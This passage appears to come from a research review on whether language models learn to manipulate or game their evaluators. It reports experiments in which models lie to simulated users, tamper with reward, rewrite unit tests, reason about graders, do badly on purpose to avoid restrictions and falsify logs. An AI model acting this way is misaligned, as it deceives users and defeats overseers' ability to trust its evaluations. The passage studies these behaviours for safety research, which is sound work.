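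The behaviour transferred readily to new topics within the same kind of conversation, and sometimes to a different kind. For example, a model trained only on the advice conversations consistently lied about bookings, which it had no chance to do in training. But its training had rewarded it for misleading users, whereas CoinRun never rewarded an agent for missing a coin. The transfer shows that manipulation can spread once a model has learned it, but is little evidence of whether a model would start manipulating people after training that never rewarded manipulation.

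Two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity mostly did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies in the booking task, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip.

These experiments used simulated users and didn't test gradual influence. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did no more harm than with one or two steps. They also explain that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. After release, an assistant may have a lot of information about its user.

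### What spreads from rewarded cheating

Denison and colleagues came closer to giving models a new opportunity in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on easier kinds of gaming, such as sycophancy, and then gave them a chance to alter their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the training used a carefully designed sequence of tasks, and the models went on to tamper with their reward only in very rare cases.

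That is mildly reassuring, since these models had far more encouragement to tamper than a model with an accurate, fixed evaluator would. It is weaker evidence about whether models will try to influence users, because a model can alter its reward without changing anyone's mind.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the o3 experiments, cites further evidence that rewarded cheating changes behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that training models on overt reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the hacking, partly prevented this, but some undesirable behaviour could remain.

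The two models that Redwood Research trained to cheat give a more direct comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, were trained on coding tasks scored only by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files, in effect rewriting their evaluator. The table gives each model's gap in the grader's favour on Højmark and colleagues' compact-loop test, with the grader set against the user.

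| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 points | 7 points |

The invented documents that the models read never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned more generally to do what graders like, even when users prefer something else. Kimi changed much less, which matches Redwood's impression that it had internalized the training less. But training had directly rewarded both models for cheating.

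A model can also return to a shortcut it gave up earlier in training. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which the model could rewrite its evaluator during training. It tried this from the start and failed, went back to solving the problems, and later returned to cheating once that earned more reward than further improvement. A developer who looked only at the middle of the run would have seen the model solving its tasks honestly. However, the later cheating was still rewarded during training, so this isn't a case of a goal diverging from reward after training has ended.

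### Models that reason about their graders

An assistant is more likely to notice a chance to influence its evaluator if it is already thinking about how somebody will judge its work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked this kind of reasoning through the same capabilities-focused o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

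During this run, the share of safety tests in which the model remarked that it might be in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the run included no training on safety tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both safety tests and difficult engineering tasks. The increase also appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

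The reasoning also depended on what was at stake. In one test, researchers told the model that a score *above* a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Over training, it reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. This reasoning did not increase when the researchers instead told it that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. The model seems to reason about its evaluators when doing so is useful, and it might also do so when it has a chance to influence them.

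Safety training had uneven effects. The table compares the late snapshot from the run with o3 as OpenAI released it.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid a restriction | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

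Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success on log falsification means the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing such thoughts down. This matters because models can respond to a grader without mentioning one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

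Explicit metagaming was rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns and about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment.

One participant in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong discussion, objects to the concept because there is no clear line around "the narrative of the scenario". The participant argues that a capable model will always consider what produced the text it is reading, and that noticing a probable test is part of understanding the situation. This is a fair objection to treating all such reasoning as suspicious, since a model can recognize a test without cheating on it.

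Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and they found no sign that the model had adopted a generally malicious character. They ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on it and saw no misaligned answers. This may be because successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of o3's training. Thinking about graders can apparently become more common without the wider misbehaviour that follows training on overt cheating.

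### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reply in the same LessWrong discussion points to the contrastive experiments as stronger evidence that models adapt to what they think graders want. Those experiments change the model's beliefs and measure how it behaves, instead of relying on its written reasoning.

In the test of whether a model keeps a promise to its supervisor, the late o3 snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. With the beliefs reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from about 300 trials. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

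The late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that graders reward finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that graders reward honesty made it much more honest. The early snapshot became more honest under both beliefs, probably because all the documents discussed honesty.

Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another authority because simpler versions of the method had given misleading results. In a trial run, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured compact loops, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and wrote compact loops. To check the improved method, they trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but in three of four tests the user-pleasing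 model still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model had also favoured the grader.

A model that seeks approval would be sensitive to the grader's preferences in this way, because it has to keep track of what earns high ratings. But none of these experiments gave a model a way to change those preferences.

The results also raise more concern about models ignoring users' instructions than about models influencing their opinions. In one example, chosen for its clarity, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The late o3 snapshot answers 4, ignoring the request without trying to persuade the user of anything. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on signs of user satisfaction in ordinary conversation and think about graders mainly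 in tasks that resemble its training. If so, coding tests may be weak evidence of how it treats people in conversation.

### A fixed evaluator that becomes changeable

No published study appears to have trained a language model with a fixed evaluator and then let the model change that evaluator's standards. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They told a model how easily its evaluator could be swayed, then tested it with a stricter evaluator than any in training.

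The model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. Correcting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned $s$ points, where $s$ measured the evaluator's suggestibility and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. Agreeing therefore earned more than correcting when $s$ was above 1, and less when it was below 1. At test, the prompt labeled the evaluator's suggestibility as zero. The table gives averages over nine training runs.

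| Training | Wrongly agreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct labels combines six runs that learned to respond strongly to the label with three that stayed as sycophantic as the original model. So whether a model learned even this fairly simple lesson about evaluators depended on the random seed.

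In the runs without labels, a model that always agreed with the user would have earned the same average reward as one that always told the truth, if all levels of suggestibility were equally common. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in CoinRun. The model wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time before training and 47.9% of the time after. Because the reward favored neither honesty nor agreement, the model seems to have kept the tendency it started with. This suggests that an assistant's attitude toward influence after fixed-evaluator training may depend heavily on what it was like beforehand.

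When Harris and colleagues changed the label to describe a more permissive evaluator, the model that had been trained with correct labels wrongly agreed more often. It had learned to adjust its honesty to how suggestible the evaluator seemed, and it did so even for a level of strictness it hadn't seen in training. An assistant with the same sensitivity might detect when a user was unusually persuadable. But these models were trained with evaluators who rewarded wrong agreement, and they had no way to make an evaluator more suggestible.

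An experiment could let the evaluator change without training the assistant any further. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes a policy that adapts to a fixed scorer from a system in which the scorer also changes in response to the policy. It notes that an exploit can persist in shared memory or in a judge's revised prompt, even if nobody updates the model's weights. Similarly, an assistant that keeps notes on its users could build on its persuasion from earlier conversations.

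Researchers could run the missing experiment with simulated users like those of Williams and colleagues. They would first train an assistant on accurate ratings from users whose standards never change. They would then test one copy with users it can persuade to accept worse answers, and another with users who listen politely but keep their standards. If both copies tried to lower users' standards equally often, that would suggest a habit of persuasion. An assistant that seeks approval should try mainly where it had learned that lower standards would raise its ratings.
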